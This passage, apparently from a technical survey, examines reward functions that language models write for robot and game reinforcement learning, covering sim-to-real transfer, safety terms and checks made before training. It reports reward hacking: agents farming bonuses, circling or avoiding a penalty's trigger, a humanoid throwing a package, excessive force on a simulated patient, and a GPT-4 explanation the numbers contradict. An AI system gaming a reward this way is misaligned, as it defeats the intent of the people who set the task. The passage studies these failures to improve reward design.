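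Wang and colleagues compared such bonuses to potential-based shaping in the first version of their paper. If the state includes the list of milestones reached, a potential can be the sum of their bonuses:

Φ(s, m) = b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b_k m_k

Each m is 1 once the agent has reached that milestone and 0 before, and each b is the bonus. Picking up the key raises the potential by 0.2 and earns almost exactly the one-time bonus. Wang and colleagues offered this as an intuition, not a guarantee, because the generated code ignores the discount factor. A true potential would subtract 0.002 at every later step and 0.2 when the episode ends, while the one-time bonus subtracts nothing, so the agent keeps the full 0.2.

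Because the agent keeps the bonus, it can be worth a detour. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and the agent can earn a one-time bonus of 0.2 after ten steps by collecting an unnecessary object. With γ = 0.99, collecting it is worthwhile even if it delays the goal by 24 steps. In DoorKey, collecting the key isn't a detour because the agent needs it to open the door. A language model that adds bonuses for optional events could still create such detours.

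Small bonuses can also add up to too much. A function that gives 0.05 for each new square the agent visits can give up to 1.5 on a grid with 30 open squares. This total is limited, but if reaching the goal ends the episode, the function rewards the agent for visiting much of the grid first.

Milestones also don't guide the agent between one event and the next. In the DoorKey run with the key bonus, the final function gives one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and subtracts 0.05 per step after the agent has stayed on one square for more than 60 steps. It also records how far right the agent has moved. Wang and colleagues describe this record as a guide for exploration, but the printed code never adds any reward for it. The agent still reached 99% success, so the two bonuses, the penalty and the goal itself were apparently enough on this small grid.

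On other grids, shaping lowered the success rate. Agents solved DoorKey-5×5, a smaller version of the task, in 99.8% of attempts without shaping and in 85.3% with the first functions Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote. On FourRooms, where the agent must find a goal in one of four connected rooms, success fell from 27.2% to 19.9% with generated shaping and to 17.7% with bonuses a person had designed and tuned. Wang and colleagues suspect that intermediate bonuses interfere with exploration in open layouts.

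## Rewards that rely on what only a simulator knows or allows

A policy trained on a sound reward function can still fail on a physical robot. A simulator computes exact values for every position, speed and contact force, which researchers call privileged state, while a robot has to measure these quantities or do without them. Movements that would burn out a real motor or tip over a real robot can also succeed in a simulator, so a policy may learn them if the reward function leaves out physical limits.

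### Why generated code reads privileged state

Generated reward code uses privileged state because the prompt includes it. The source code or variable list in the prompt contains exact poses and velocities, and the instructions, such as those printed in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), tell the model not to assume any other fields. The model picks from these variables, whose names and types don't show whether a robot could measure them. People write rewards the same way, and the same paper notes that reward code in simulators conventionally reads privileged state.

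Two reward functions that GPT-4 wrote show how common this is. Both come from *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which extended Eureka to policies that are trained in a simulator and then run on real robots. One function trained the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to walk at 2 metres per second. The other trained a robot hand with three fingers and a thumb to rotate a cube.

| Task | Terms based on what the policy observes | Terms based on privileged state |
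|---|---|---|
| Walking | Tilt, joint limits, smoothness of the actions | Forward speed, torso height |
| Cube rotation | Distance of the fingers from their starting pose | Spin and drift of the cube, whether it has fallen |

The hand's policy receives only the 16 joint angles and their history, so it never observes the cube, but it still worked on the real hand. The best policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians (about one and a half turns) in 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 radians for a human-designed reward and training setup. The average over all the generated setups was 4.67 radians, with a large spread.

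### When privileged state becomes a fault

The walking and cube policies worked because the robot runs only the policy, not the reward function. So using privileged state in a reward is not a fault by itself, but it causes problems when training continues on the robot, when the policy can't observe what it is rewarded for, or when someone wants to compute the reward from real data.

If training continues on the real robot, the algorithm still needs a reward after every step, but the object's exact pose is no longer available. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *TwinBridge* for five laboratory tasks, such as loading a tube into a centrifuge. In a simulated copy of the lab, they built a reward from exact contact, alignment and insertion states. They then trained a second model to predict the same events and progress from camera images, including a small set of labelled real images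 to help it handle the change in appearance from simulation to reality. This model supplied the reward on the real robot.

After at most 25 minutes of real practice per task, the robot succeeded in 49 of the last 50 attempts (98%). Part of this success came from starting with a policy trained in simulation. Without it, the camera-based reward led to 92% success, and a reward given only for the final outcome led to 44%. These figures come from ten attempts per task. The study isn't about rewards written by language models, but the conversion should also work for generated code that reads contact or alignment.

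The same difficulty arises when training moves to a learned world model, which generates video of what would happen next. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for such models, the original simulator's success test reads the spatial state of the scene. A generated video has no such state, so the test can't score it unless another program first reconstructs where everything is.

A policy can sometimes infer a quantity that it is rewarded for but can't observe. The Go1 has no reading of its torso height, but on flat ground its joint angles and the direction of gravity largely determine it. Other quantities can't be inferred from the sensor readings. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, no sensor can distinguish a bulb that the socket is holding from one that merely rests in the same position. If a reward function rewards letting go only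 when the socket holds the bulb, the policy gets different rewards in situations it can't tell apart, so it can at best choose the action with the higher average reward.

Real data can also lack the variables that the reward code reads. Ma and colleagues judged the real Go1 by its speed and distance on a five-metre track, which they could measure without knowing its torso height at each step. A recording that does contain the necessary positions can be used to test the reward code. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes such a test on a mobile robot that a person controlled remotely. The generated reward functions scored the recorded movements, and should have given successful attempts a higher average reward than failed ones.

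Reward functions written from a plain request ranked the successful attempt higher in about 53.9% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. With guidance from the paper's own method, they did so in about 96.5%. The test did not include training a policy, so it shows that the guided functions can identify success in real data, but not that a robot could learn from them.

### Estimating the state from cameras

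One remedy is to measure what the simulator provided for free. Xie and colleagues did this when they moved policies for Pick Cube and Stack Cube to a Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. Their policies expected object poses as input, so the real system had to supply them at every step:

1. A depth camera takes a picture and records the distance to each point in it.
2. The Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects in images, marks the pixels that belong to each cube.
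3. Combining the outline with the distances gives a cloud of points on the cube's visible surface.
4. The system estimates the cube's pose from these points and passes it to the policy.

The estimate goes to the policy, and nothing on the real arm computes a reward. If training continued there, the same pipeline could send the estimate to a reward function, but any error in the estimate would then cause an error in the reward.

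Such errors can be large relative to the task. The camera sees only the near side of an object, so the point cloud is incomplete. If it sees just the front face of a 4-centimetre cube, the average of the visible points lies 2 centimetres in front of the true centre. A distance term with a steep slope near the target would change considerably over 2 centimetres. Xie and colleagues also added random noise during the transfer and did some minor calibration. Their pictures and videos show the arm completing both tasks, so the transfer is possible, but they don't show how reliable it is.

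A printed marker on the object makes the estimate easier. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of rewards learned from preferences, used one with an external camera on the same type of arm. On the real robot, its policies pushed a cube successfully in 70% of attempts and picked one up and moved it in 85%. Markers are practical in a laboratory but not in a kitchen, and neither method helps when the robot's hand hides the object.

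### A teacher that knows everything and a student that doesn't

Teacher-student distillation avoids estimating the state. A teacher policy learns in simulation from privileged observations, and a student policy learns to produce the same actions from the robot's own sensors. Text2Touch used this method to train a robot hand to rotate objects. The teacher receives the object's exact pose and velocity, while the student receives only joint readings and signals from touch sensors in the fingertips.

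Field and colleagues first trained teachers on generated rewards and recorded their behaviour in simulation. They trained each student to minimise the average squared difference between its action and the teacher's, then copied it to the real hand without further tuning. The student learns only from the teacher's actions, not from the reward, so the reward function can read any variable in the simulator.

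On the real hand, they compared three generated rewards with a human-written one, using ten household objects, three axes of rotation, and the palm facing up or down. The table shows full rotations per episode at each stage:

| Source of the reward | Teacher in simulation | Student, heavier objects | Student, new shapes | Student on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.92 | 2.94 | 2.44 | 0.99 |
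| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 3.35 | 2.62 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 3.32 | 2.47 | 1.37 |

The stages use different objects, and the first column gives the best of several training runs, so the drop from left to right doesn't measure only the effects of distillation or the real world. All the policies lost most of their rotations by the time they ran on hardware. The generated rewards still beat the human-written one, but their ranking changed. DeepSeek-R1's reward produced the weakest of the three generated teachers but the best policy on hardware, with 38% more rotations than the human-written reward, so choosing a reward by simulation score alone would have missed it.

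That average covers six combinations of palm direction and axis. The DeepSeek-R1 policy was clearly better than the human-designed policy in three, about level in two and somewhat worse in one. With the palm down, for instance, it managed 1.78 rotations about one axis, compared with 0.67 for the human-designed policy.

The ranking on stability also reversed. In simulation, the human-written reward led to the longest episodes, which suggested a steadier grip. On the real hand, it led to the shortest, at 20.0 seconds, compared with 25.1 for DeepSeek-R1's. Field and colleagues suspect that the touch sensors explain the reversal. The simulator treats fingertips as rigid, so the contact signal switches on and off abruptly, while the real fingertips are soft and their signal changes smoothly. Policies trained for fast rotation had become sensitive to small changes in contact. That sensitivity caused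 drops in simulation, but on the real hand it may have helped them detect a slip in time to regrasp. This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it separately.

Distillation can't give the student information that its sensors don't carry. Take the light bulb again. Suppose the teacher opens its hand fully (action 1) when the socket holds the bulb and keeps it closed (action 0) when the bulb is loose. If the socket holds the bulb in a share p of the recorded cases, a student that can't tell the two apart minimises

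p(a − 1)² + (1 − p)a²

and the minimum is at a = p. With p = 0.6, the student opens its hand 60% of the way every time, which the teacher never does. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises that in such cases the student must learn a robust response or the robot needs another sensor. Here a robust response might be to give the bulb an extra turn every time before letting go.

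The same text describes a variant without a second policy. Algorithms such as PPO train a critic, a model that estimates the return from the current state, alongside the policy. The critic can use the full simulator state because it isn't needed after training, while the policy receives only what the robot will be able to observe. This makes learning easier without making the policy depend on inputs the robot won't have, but it doesn't give the policy the state of the bulb either.

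### Restricting the variables

A designer can also keep privileged variables out of the reward by leaving them out of the prompt. Text2Reward's expert-written class list already filters variables this way. If the list contains only quantities the robot can measure, the generated reward can run on the robot as well as in the simulator.

This restriction also removes useful reward terms. The cube-rotation function would lose three of its four terms, leaving only the reward for keeping the fingers near their starting pose, so a hand that never moved would score perfectly. A policy that trains entirely in simulation would lose guidance for little benefit.

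It makes more sense to restrict the policy's inputs and leave the reward alone, or to label each variable in the prompt as measurable or simulator-only so that the language model can account for the deployment plan. Neither DrEureka nor Text2Touch tests such labels. The best generated functions in Text2Touch used between 5 and 12 of the available variables, although the prompt didn't ask for few, while the human-written function used 66. An engineer who had to replace the simulator-only variables with measurements would therefore have fewer to replace.

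### Gaits that work only in simulation

A reward can also fail on hardware because of what it leaves out. If the task is to move fast and the reward has no terms for the motors or posture, training will find whatever movement scores best under the simulator's physics. Ma and colleagues point out that a search such as Eureka's makes this worse. Over-exerting the motors often raises the task metric in simulation, so the search favours reward functions without safety terms.

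The Go1 shows how this happens. When the prompt asked only for a speed of 2 metres per second, the search ended with this reward:

R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25|Δa| − 0.25|ω|

Here v is the forward speed, Δa is the change in the action since the last step, and ω is the body's rotation speed. The function discourages jerky actions and a spinning body. It doesn't measure the torso's height or tilt, or which parts of the robot touch the ground. In simulation, the robot learned to run with three feet and its hip dragging along the floor. On the real track, it fell on its face at the starting line.

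### Penalties added afterwards

The obvious repair is to add a penalty to the finished reward, but its size is hard to get right. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty for effort that grows in proportion to speed, c × v, and ignore the two smaller terms. The speed term gives 1 per step at 2 metres per second and 0.135 for standing still. The best speed then depends on c as follows:

| Penalty weight c | Best speed |
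|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.3 | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.5 | 1.4 m/s, about level with standing still |
| 0.6 | 0 |

As c increases, the robot's best speed falls gradually until, just above c = 0.5, it does best by standing still. Learning can fail at a lower c. Starting from rest, the speed term rises by only 0.27 for each metre per second, so at c = 0.3 the first slow steps reduce the total reward. An untrained robot could therefore settle on standing still, even though walking at 1.7 metres per second would give over three times the reward.

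Ma and colleagues say they did not add penalties afterwards because a dominating safety term can make the behaviour degenerate and overly conservative. A person would also have to write the terms and work out how they interact with a reward function written by GPT-4.

### The safety instruction

DrEureka puts the safety requirements into the task description instead, so that GPT-4 writes the safety terms and the task terms together. For the Go1, the added text asks for steady and stable movement with little change between actions. It also states that the torso should stay near a height of 0.34 metres and upright, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. GPT-4's final function multiplies five factors:

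R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5u) × J × exp(−0.1|Δa|)

Here h is the torso's height and u measures its tilt. J is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise.

This reward multiplies its factors, so a torso 10 centimetres too low reduces it by 39% at any speed, and a tilt of 15 degrees reduces it by 73%. If the factors were added instead, extra speed could make up for bad posture. The robot also has less incentive to stand still, because the factors can't make the reward negative. Walking at full speed gives a higher reward than standing upright and still as long as the posture and smoothness factors together stay above 0.135. Unlike the human-written reward, this one has no term for motor torque, so it limits over-exertion only indirectly.

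The prompt for a harder task, walking on a yoga ball, also guards against timid behaviour by telling GPT-4 to keep the weights of its safety terms small. It suggests about 0.00001 for any term based on raw torques, because those values are large in that simulator. The designer therefore still supplies some of the numbers, and the torso height of 0.34 metres also came from a person. The instruction thus partly passes on an engineer's knowledge.

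### The ablation on the real Go1

To test the instruction, Ma and colleagues trained policies with and without it and changed nothing else. With the instruction, the robot reached 1.70 metres per second in simulation and 1.21 on the real track. Without it, the robot reached 1.83 in simulation but didn't move forward on the track.

The simulation score therefore ranks the wrong policy higher. The task metric for this robot is exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), summed over the episode. At a constant 1.83 metres per second it is 0.89 per step, and at 1.70 it is 0.70. A search that compared these two rewards would keep the one that leads to the face-plant. The metric has no safety terms even when the prompt does, so a search could still drift towards the candidates with the weakest penalties. The comparison covers only one final reward function per condition, on one robot and one task.

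Those policies trained without domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy doesn't rely on one exact setting. DrEureka has GPT-4 choose the ranges. Before that, it runs the first policy in altered simulations and records which values the policy can cope with, and GPT-4 chooses within those limits. The next table separates the effect of the reward from that of the randomisation:

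| Reward | Randomisation | Speed on the real track |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no safety instruction | None | 0 m/s |
| Generated, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 m/s |
| Generated, with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 m/s |
| Generated, with safety instruction | GPT-4's, average of 16 versions | 1.66 m/s |
| Human-written | Human-designed | 1.32 m/s |

With the same human-designed randomisation, the generated and human-written rewards led to nearly the same real-world speed. Most of DrEureka's advantage over the human setup on this track therefore came from its randomisation. Without the safety instruction, the robot fell instead of walking.

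A careful reward can't make up for bad randomisation, though. When GPT-4 chose the randomisation ranges without knowing which values the first policy could handle, the 16 policies trained on the same reward function as the others, but 15 of them moved in jerky and dangerous ways, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

### Harmful force and newer models

More recent systems still produce behaviour that is acceptable only in simulation. Lee and colleagues ran Eureka with GPT-5 on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Eureka succeeded in 52% of attempts, but often in ways the instruction hadn't asked for. When told to stay in contact with a package and push it to a target, the humanoid threw it. A real robot that did this could break the package or injure someone.

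*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares several reward-writing systems on common benchmarks, describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a generated reward scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. In the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Both raters were also authors on the paper, but few people would disagree that a humanoid flailing its way forward looks unnatural.

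Force is hard to judge from a video. On the care tasks, raters' judgements of whether the robot had done the job correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36, compared with 0.78 on a set of simpler arm tasks). Privileged state helps here because it includes the exact contact force from the simulator. A reward function can therefore penalise dangerous pressure at every training step, even if the finished robot has no force sensor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that reward terms over measured state are easy to compute in simulation but cover only the conditions that someone thought to measure.

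Lee and colleagues' own system used contact readings in this way for the package task. At first, its humanoid moved the box by leaning on it with its torso. The revised function multiplies the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact readings, so forward movement brings no reward if either hand comes off the box. A vision-language model scored videos of the task from 0 to 1 on how well they followed the instruction. It gave the early policy 0.30 and a later one 0.68.

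## Checks made before training

Training a policy is a slow way to find out that a reward function is faulty. On the twelve robot-arm tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test CARD, one training run took between half an hour and 4.1 hours. Calculating the reward for some made-up or stored states takes seconds, and many faults already show up there. Which ones depends on the check:

| Check | What it needs | What it can expose |
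|---|---|---|
| Vary one input | A few made-up states | Reversed terms, wrong array shapes, flat stretches |
| Calculate each term's range | Limits for each variable | Terms that are negligible, dominating or unbounded |
| Compare returns | A few sketched episodes | Farming, success bonuses that are too small |
| Ask a second model to review the code | A description of the environment | Wrong names, code that departs from its comments |
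| Compare drafts with one another | Several drafts | Duplicates |
| Rank stored episodes | Recorded successes and failures | Rewards that favour failure |

### Tests on hand-made states

The cabinet function described at the start gives up to 0.5 per step for a hand near the handle and 10 for an open door, and subtracts a little for effort. The simplest test moves the hand away from the handle, keeps everything else fixed and looks at the distance term:

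```python
hand   = torch.tensor([[0.0, 0, 0], [0.1, 0, 0], [0.4, 0, 0], [1.0, 0, 0]])
handle = torch.zeros(4, 3)
shut, still = torch.zeros(4), torch.zeros(4, 9)

_, terms = compute_reward(hand, handle, shut, still)
assert terms["reach"].shape == (4,)         # one value per robot
assert (terms["reach"].diff() < 0).all()    # falls as the hand moves away
```

The last line fails if the minus sign in the exponential is missing, and the line before it fails if the code omits `dim=-1`.

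The same kind of test would have exposed the fault in GPT-4's spin penalty, which shrinks as the object spins faster, but only if the test included speeds above the penalty's threshold. The person writing the test also has to know which way each term should move. Someone who wrongly thinks that action 0 means "move right" will write a test that passes a reward function with the same mistake.

To find the range of each term, the tester evaluates it at the extremes of its inputs. Here `reach` runs from 0 to 0.5, `effort` from −0.09 to 0, and `opened` is either 0 or 10. The tester then repeats the test with inputs ten times larger than expected to see whether each term has a limit. A raw velocity term grows tenfold, while a decaying exponential stays below its maximum.

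Judged by these ranges, the cabinet function looks safe, since an open door is worth 20 times as much as a hand on the handle. Comparing whole episodes gives a different answer. Suppose an episode lasts up to 200 steps, an open door ends it, and γ is 0.99. The hand starts 50 centimetres away and needs ten steps to reach the handle and ten more to open the door. Ignoring effort, the function gives:

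| Behaviour | Steps | Discounted return | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 50 cm away | 200 | 3.5 | 0.04 |
| Swing between the handle and 10 cm away | 200 | 32.9 | 0.39 |
| Hold the handle | 200 | 40.5 | 0.49 |
| Open the door | 20 | 14.5 | 0.85 |

Holding the handle gives nearly three times the return of opening the door, but only because the episode ends when the door opens. The test therefore has to use the same discount factor and the same rule for ending episodes as training.

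Reward functions written by people often fail such a comparison. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compared two imagined drives using published reward functions for self-driving cars. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which the paper could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return.

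### A second model as critic

*Auto MC-Reward*, the Minecraft system, has a language model review each reward function before training. GPT-4 writes the function and explains its reasoning in comments. The critic, a separate request to GPT-4, receives the code, the task, the input variables, some design rules, and facts about the game, such as block names and how far the agent can see. It returns its reasoning, a pass or fail, and a criticism that the writer uses to revise the code. If the function fails three reviews, the system trains the agent with the latest revision anyway.

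The critic is instructed to check whether the code matches its comments, follows the design rules and fits the facts about the game. Its instructions exempt it from checking whether the function meets the task description, so a function that consistently rewards the wrong thing can pass.

One design rule prevents the language model from setting the size of the reward. The system keeps only the sign of two sub-rewards, giving 1 or −1 for events such as reaching the goal or dying, and 0.1 or −0.1 for intermediate progress, so neither term can grow without limit. But 0.1 at every step adds up to about 10 after discounting at γ = 0.99, ten times the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent can still farm the progress reward.

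The paper tested the parts of the system on a task in which the agent searches for diamonds underground, where lava often kills it:

| Parts in use | Success | Deaths | Escapes from lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer only | 35.1% | 58.2% | 30.4% |
| Writer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Writer and analysis of failed episodes | 43.1% | 47.8% | 64.8% |
| All three | 45.2% | 45.2% | 70.0% |

The critic raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points on its own and by 2.1 points when added to the analysis of failures. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. The larger gain matters more than its size suggests, because training started from a policy that had learned by imitation and already succeeded 38.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning with the writer alone made that policy worse.

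In an example from *Auto MC-Reward*, a language model asked to penalise lava may write code that looks for a block called "magma". The code runs, but the agent never gets the penalty. A critic with the list of block names in its prompt can spot the mismatch.

The check before training doesn't catch every mismatch. In a diamond-search function printed in the paper, a comment describes a penalty for being close to lava, but the code subtracts 1 whenever lava is in view, which can be up to 64 metres away. In one series of revisions, an early version rewarded movement, and the agent collected the reward by going back and forth. A later version penalised visible lava, and the agent stared up or down to keep the lava out of view. The system found both problems only by analysing episodes after training.

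Since GPT-4 both writes and reviews the code, the critic may also share the writer's mistake. Allowing three reviews doesn't help with this, because reviewing stops once the critic approves the code. Later rounds only give the writer more chances to fix faults the critic has already found. Putting facts in the prompt helps more, as with the block names. Using a different model as critic might also help, but the ablation doesn't test that.

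### Agreement between drafts

The screening step in URDP, the system that sets weights with an optimiser, compares a model's drafts with one another. Yang and colleagues base it on self-consistency, the observation that a language model's answers tend to agree on subjects it has learned well. The system scores how similar terms are in wording and in meaning, and treats two terms as the same if the higher score is above 0.95.

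This check discards only duplicates, so it saves computing time but doesn't test whether a term is correct. Yang and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a way to identify ineffective terms without simulation.

Agreement among drafts can make a fault look reliable. If 12 of 16 drafts use the same decaying exponential as a speed penalty, that penalty gets a low uncertainty score, even though it shrinks as speed increases. The filter might also discard a correct draft as a near-copy of a faulty one, because a missing minus sign changes only one character, so two versions of a 60-character line are about 98% identical.

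### CARD's ranking of stored episodes

Sun and colleagues' CARD tests a revised function on episodes that earlier policies have already produced. They call the test trajectory preference evaluation (a trajectory is the record of one episode). The procedure is:

1. The model writes a first reward function, and CARD trains a policy with it.
2. CARD records 100 episodes, each of which either completes the task or fails.
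3. The model receives the training results and revises the function.
4. CARD calculates the new function's average reward per step for each stored episode.
5. If successes outrank failures often enough (the threshold is 0.8), CARD trains a policy with the new function and stores its episodes too.
6. Otherwise, CARD skips training. It tells the model how often successes ranked higher and shows it a success and a failure step by step.
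7. The model revises the function again.

The first reward function always goes into training without this test, because there are no stored episodes yet. The test also needs at least one successful episode and one failed episode, so it can't be used while every policy fails.

In the standard setting of two revisions, CARD must complete one training run and its test can cancel the other, so it can save at most half of its training runs. Training once on each of the twelve tasks takes 13.3 hours in total, so the test could save at most that much across the benchmark by cancelling one run per task. Sun and colleagues don't report how many runs it cancelled.

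CARD matched or beat the expert-written reward on 10 of the 12 tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the preference feedback on three tasks, success rates dropped. On one of them, Door Unlock, the first revision had no effect. After the model was given feedback that the reward ranked failures above successes, it added a success bonus, and the success rate rose sharply.

A third revision improved results on Door Unlock but made them considerably worse on Turn Faucet and Handle Press Side. CARD ends with a revision and never uses the final function to rank episodes before returning it.

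The test can pass a faulty reward function because it uses averages. Sun and colleagues chose averages because a long failure can collect more total reward than a short success. But the agent is trained to maximise total reward, so it can favour a long failure for the same reason. In the cabinet example, opening the door has the highest average reward, at 0.85 per step, so the function would pass even though the agent would collect more in total by holding the handle.

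### A suspicious success in Lift Cube

The published record of CARD's Lift Cube run suggests that the stored episodes themselves need checking. Two successive revisions of the reward function scored the same two episodes:

| | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on distance | −2 | −1 |
| Weight on motor commands | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Weight on height lifted | 2 | 10 |
| Reward for grasping | 0.5 | 0.5 |
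| Return of the success (104 steps) | −170.08 | −85.04 |
| Return of the failure (200 steps) | −33.37 | −15.37 |

Both revisions ranked the failed episode above the successful one, so CARD skipped training each time. But the successful episode's return halved exactly, to every printed digit, along with the weights on distance and motor commands, even though the weight on height rose fivefold and the grasp reward stayed the same. This is possible only if the height and grasp terms were zero at every step. According to these numbers, the robot never grasped or lifted the cube in the episode labelled a success, and its gripper was on average 70 to 80 centimetres from the cube.

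Either the label was wrong or CARD calculated the rewards from the wrong states. The second could happen if the system saved the robot's movements but didn't restore the cube's position. GPT-4 didn't detect the error. Its explanation was that the successful episode received the lifting reward only in the last steps and that the failed episode received the grasp reward consistently, but the printed returns allow at most five steps of grasping in the whole failed episode.

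In its standard setting, CARD returns the second revision of the function. Sun and colleagues report that CARD did at least as well as the competing systems on all tasks, so this function apparently worked even though it had failed the ranking. Scoring the stored episodes first with a trusted reward, such as the expert's, would probably have revealed the problem.

### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

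A pass or fail doesn't show how close a reward function comes to the right ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure this with the trajectory alignment coefficient. *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, an earlier workshop paper, had introduced it to study reward functions that people had written. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

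σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the cabinet example, a person would rank opening the door first and might consider the three failures equally bad. The function ranks opening the door above staying away but below the other two failures. So P = 1, Q = 2, X = 0 and Y = 3, and the coefficient is −1/√18, or about −0.24. If the episode continued after the door opened, P would be 3 and Q would be 0, and the coefficient would rise to 0.71. It would reach 1 only if the function also scored the three failures equally.

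A fairly high coefficient can hide a serious fault. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, though a person would probably rather leave the car parked. These four options make six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them correctly, giving a coefficient of 0.67. But the error in the sixth pair encourages dangerous driving, so the pairs in disagreement are worth checking as well as the coefficient.

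Computing the coefficient doesn't require a correct reward function for comparison. Rescaling the reward or adding potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely. A direct comparison of reward values would count these harmless changes as differences.

Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps people. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world. The practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time from the code alone, and 93% with the coefficient. The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories was derived from the task metric, so the study didn't test how well the method copes with inconsistent human judgements.

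In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. The rewards from those six led to landings on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 points, so one person's reward probably worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

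Neither study involved rewards written by language models. The closest evidence on generated code is the test described earlier on recordings of a mobile robot, in which rewards generated from a plain request ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than chance.

### Exploits that no stored episode contains

A ranking covers only the behaviour in the stored episodes, so the DoorKey function that gives 0.02 for every forward step can pass. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal in 40 steps has a return of about 1.17. An untrained agent that picks among its seven actions at random steps forward one time in seven and collects about 0.29. If the stored failures all come from untrained agents, every success outranks every failure. The stored episodes don't include the agent that walks in circles and collects 1.5, more than the agent that reaches the goal, because an agent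 learns to do that only when it is trained with this reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in reward models that learn from people's preferences. Such a model can make very few errors on comparisons it wasn't trained on and still have learned the wrong reward, for example by relying on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour. Testing the model on new comparisons from the same kinds of episodes doesn't reveal the fault.

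More varied episodes reduce the risk. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their four-by-four grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200, though a robot arm can fail in many more ways.

Testers can fill some of the gaps with hand-made episodes, such as an agent moving in a loop or a robot staying idle, without training anything. Comparing the return from circling with the return from reaching the goal would expose the DoorKey fault. CARD's test would still miss it, because circling earns only 0.015 per step on average, while reaching the goal earns about 0.04.

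## Feeding training statistics back to the model

Tests before training can catch a reversed term or a bonus that is too small, but only a training run can show what an agent will learn from a reward function. Reward reflection turns the record of such a run into text and returns it to the language model, which then revises the code. Ma and colleagues introduced the method with Eureka, whose prompt therefore asks for a dictionary of separate reward terms as well as the total.

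### What the model receives

During training, Eureka records the task metric, the average episode length and the average value of each reward term at regular intervals. The feedback text lists ten values for each quantity, followed by the maximum, mean and minimum. The table shows four of the ten checkpoints from one of Ma and colleagues' runs, in which a five-fingered hand turned an object to a series of target orientations. The reward function had only one term, which rewarded closeness to the target orientation.

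| | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation term | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Task metric (targets reached in a row) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 3.72 | 8.83 |
| Episode length in steps | 7 | 384 | 406 | 434 |

The prompt also includes instructions for reading the lists. If the success rate stays near zero, the model "must rewrite the entire reward function". If a term barely changes, then according to the prompt "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written", and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it.

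Ma and colleagues give two reasons for including the separate terms. The task metric is one number for the whole policy, so it doesn't show which line of code to change. A reward's effect also depends on the training algorithm, and the lists show how the chosen algorithm responded to each term.

Following the prompt's instructions can lead to the wrong change, as the table shows. The rotation term hardly changed after the second checkpoint, so under the prompt's rule the model should have rescaled, rewritten or discarded it. But it was the only term, and the policy was improving steadily, from roughly 460 steps per target to about 50. The term probably stayed flat because the simulator sets a new target as soon as the hand reaches the old one. A faster hand goes from far from the target to near it in less time, but the cycle is the same, so the term's average doesn't change. GPT-4 kept the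 term, which it called "mostly adequate", and added the penalty for fast spinning that fades as the spin increases.

### Eureka's search, step by step

Reward reflection is one step in a larger search. For each task, Eureka does the following:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the task description and the environment code.
2. Eureka trains one policy with each function that runs, and measures it with the task metric.
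3. It selects the function with the highest task metric in this round.
4. If that function also beats the best one from all earlier rounds, Eureka saves it as the new overall best.
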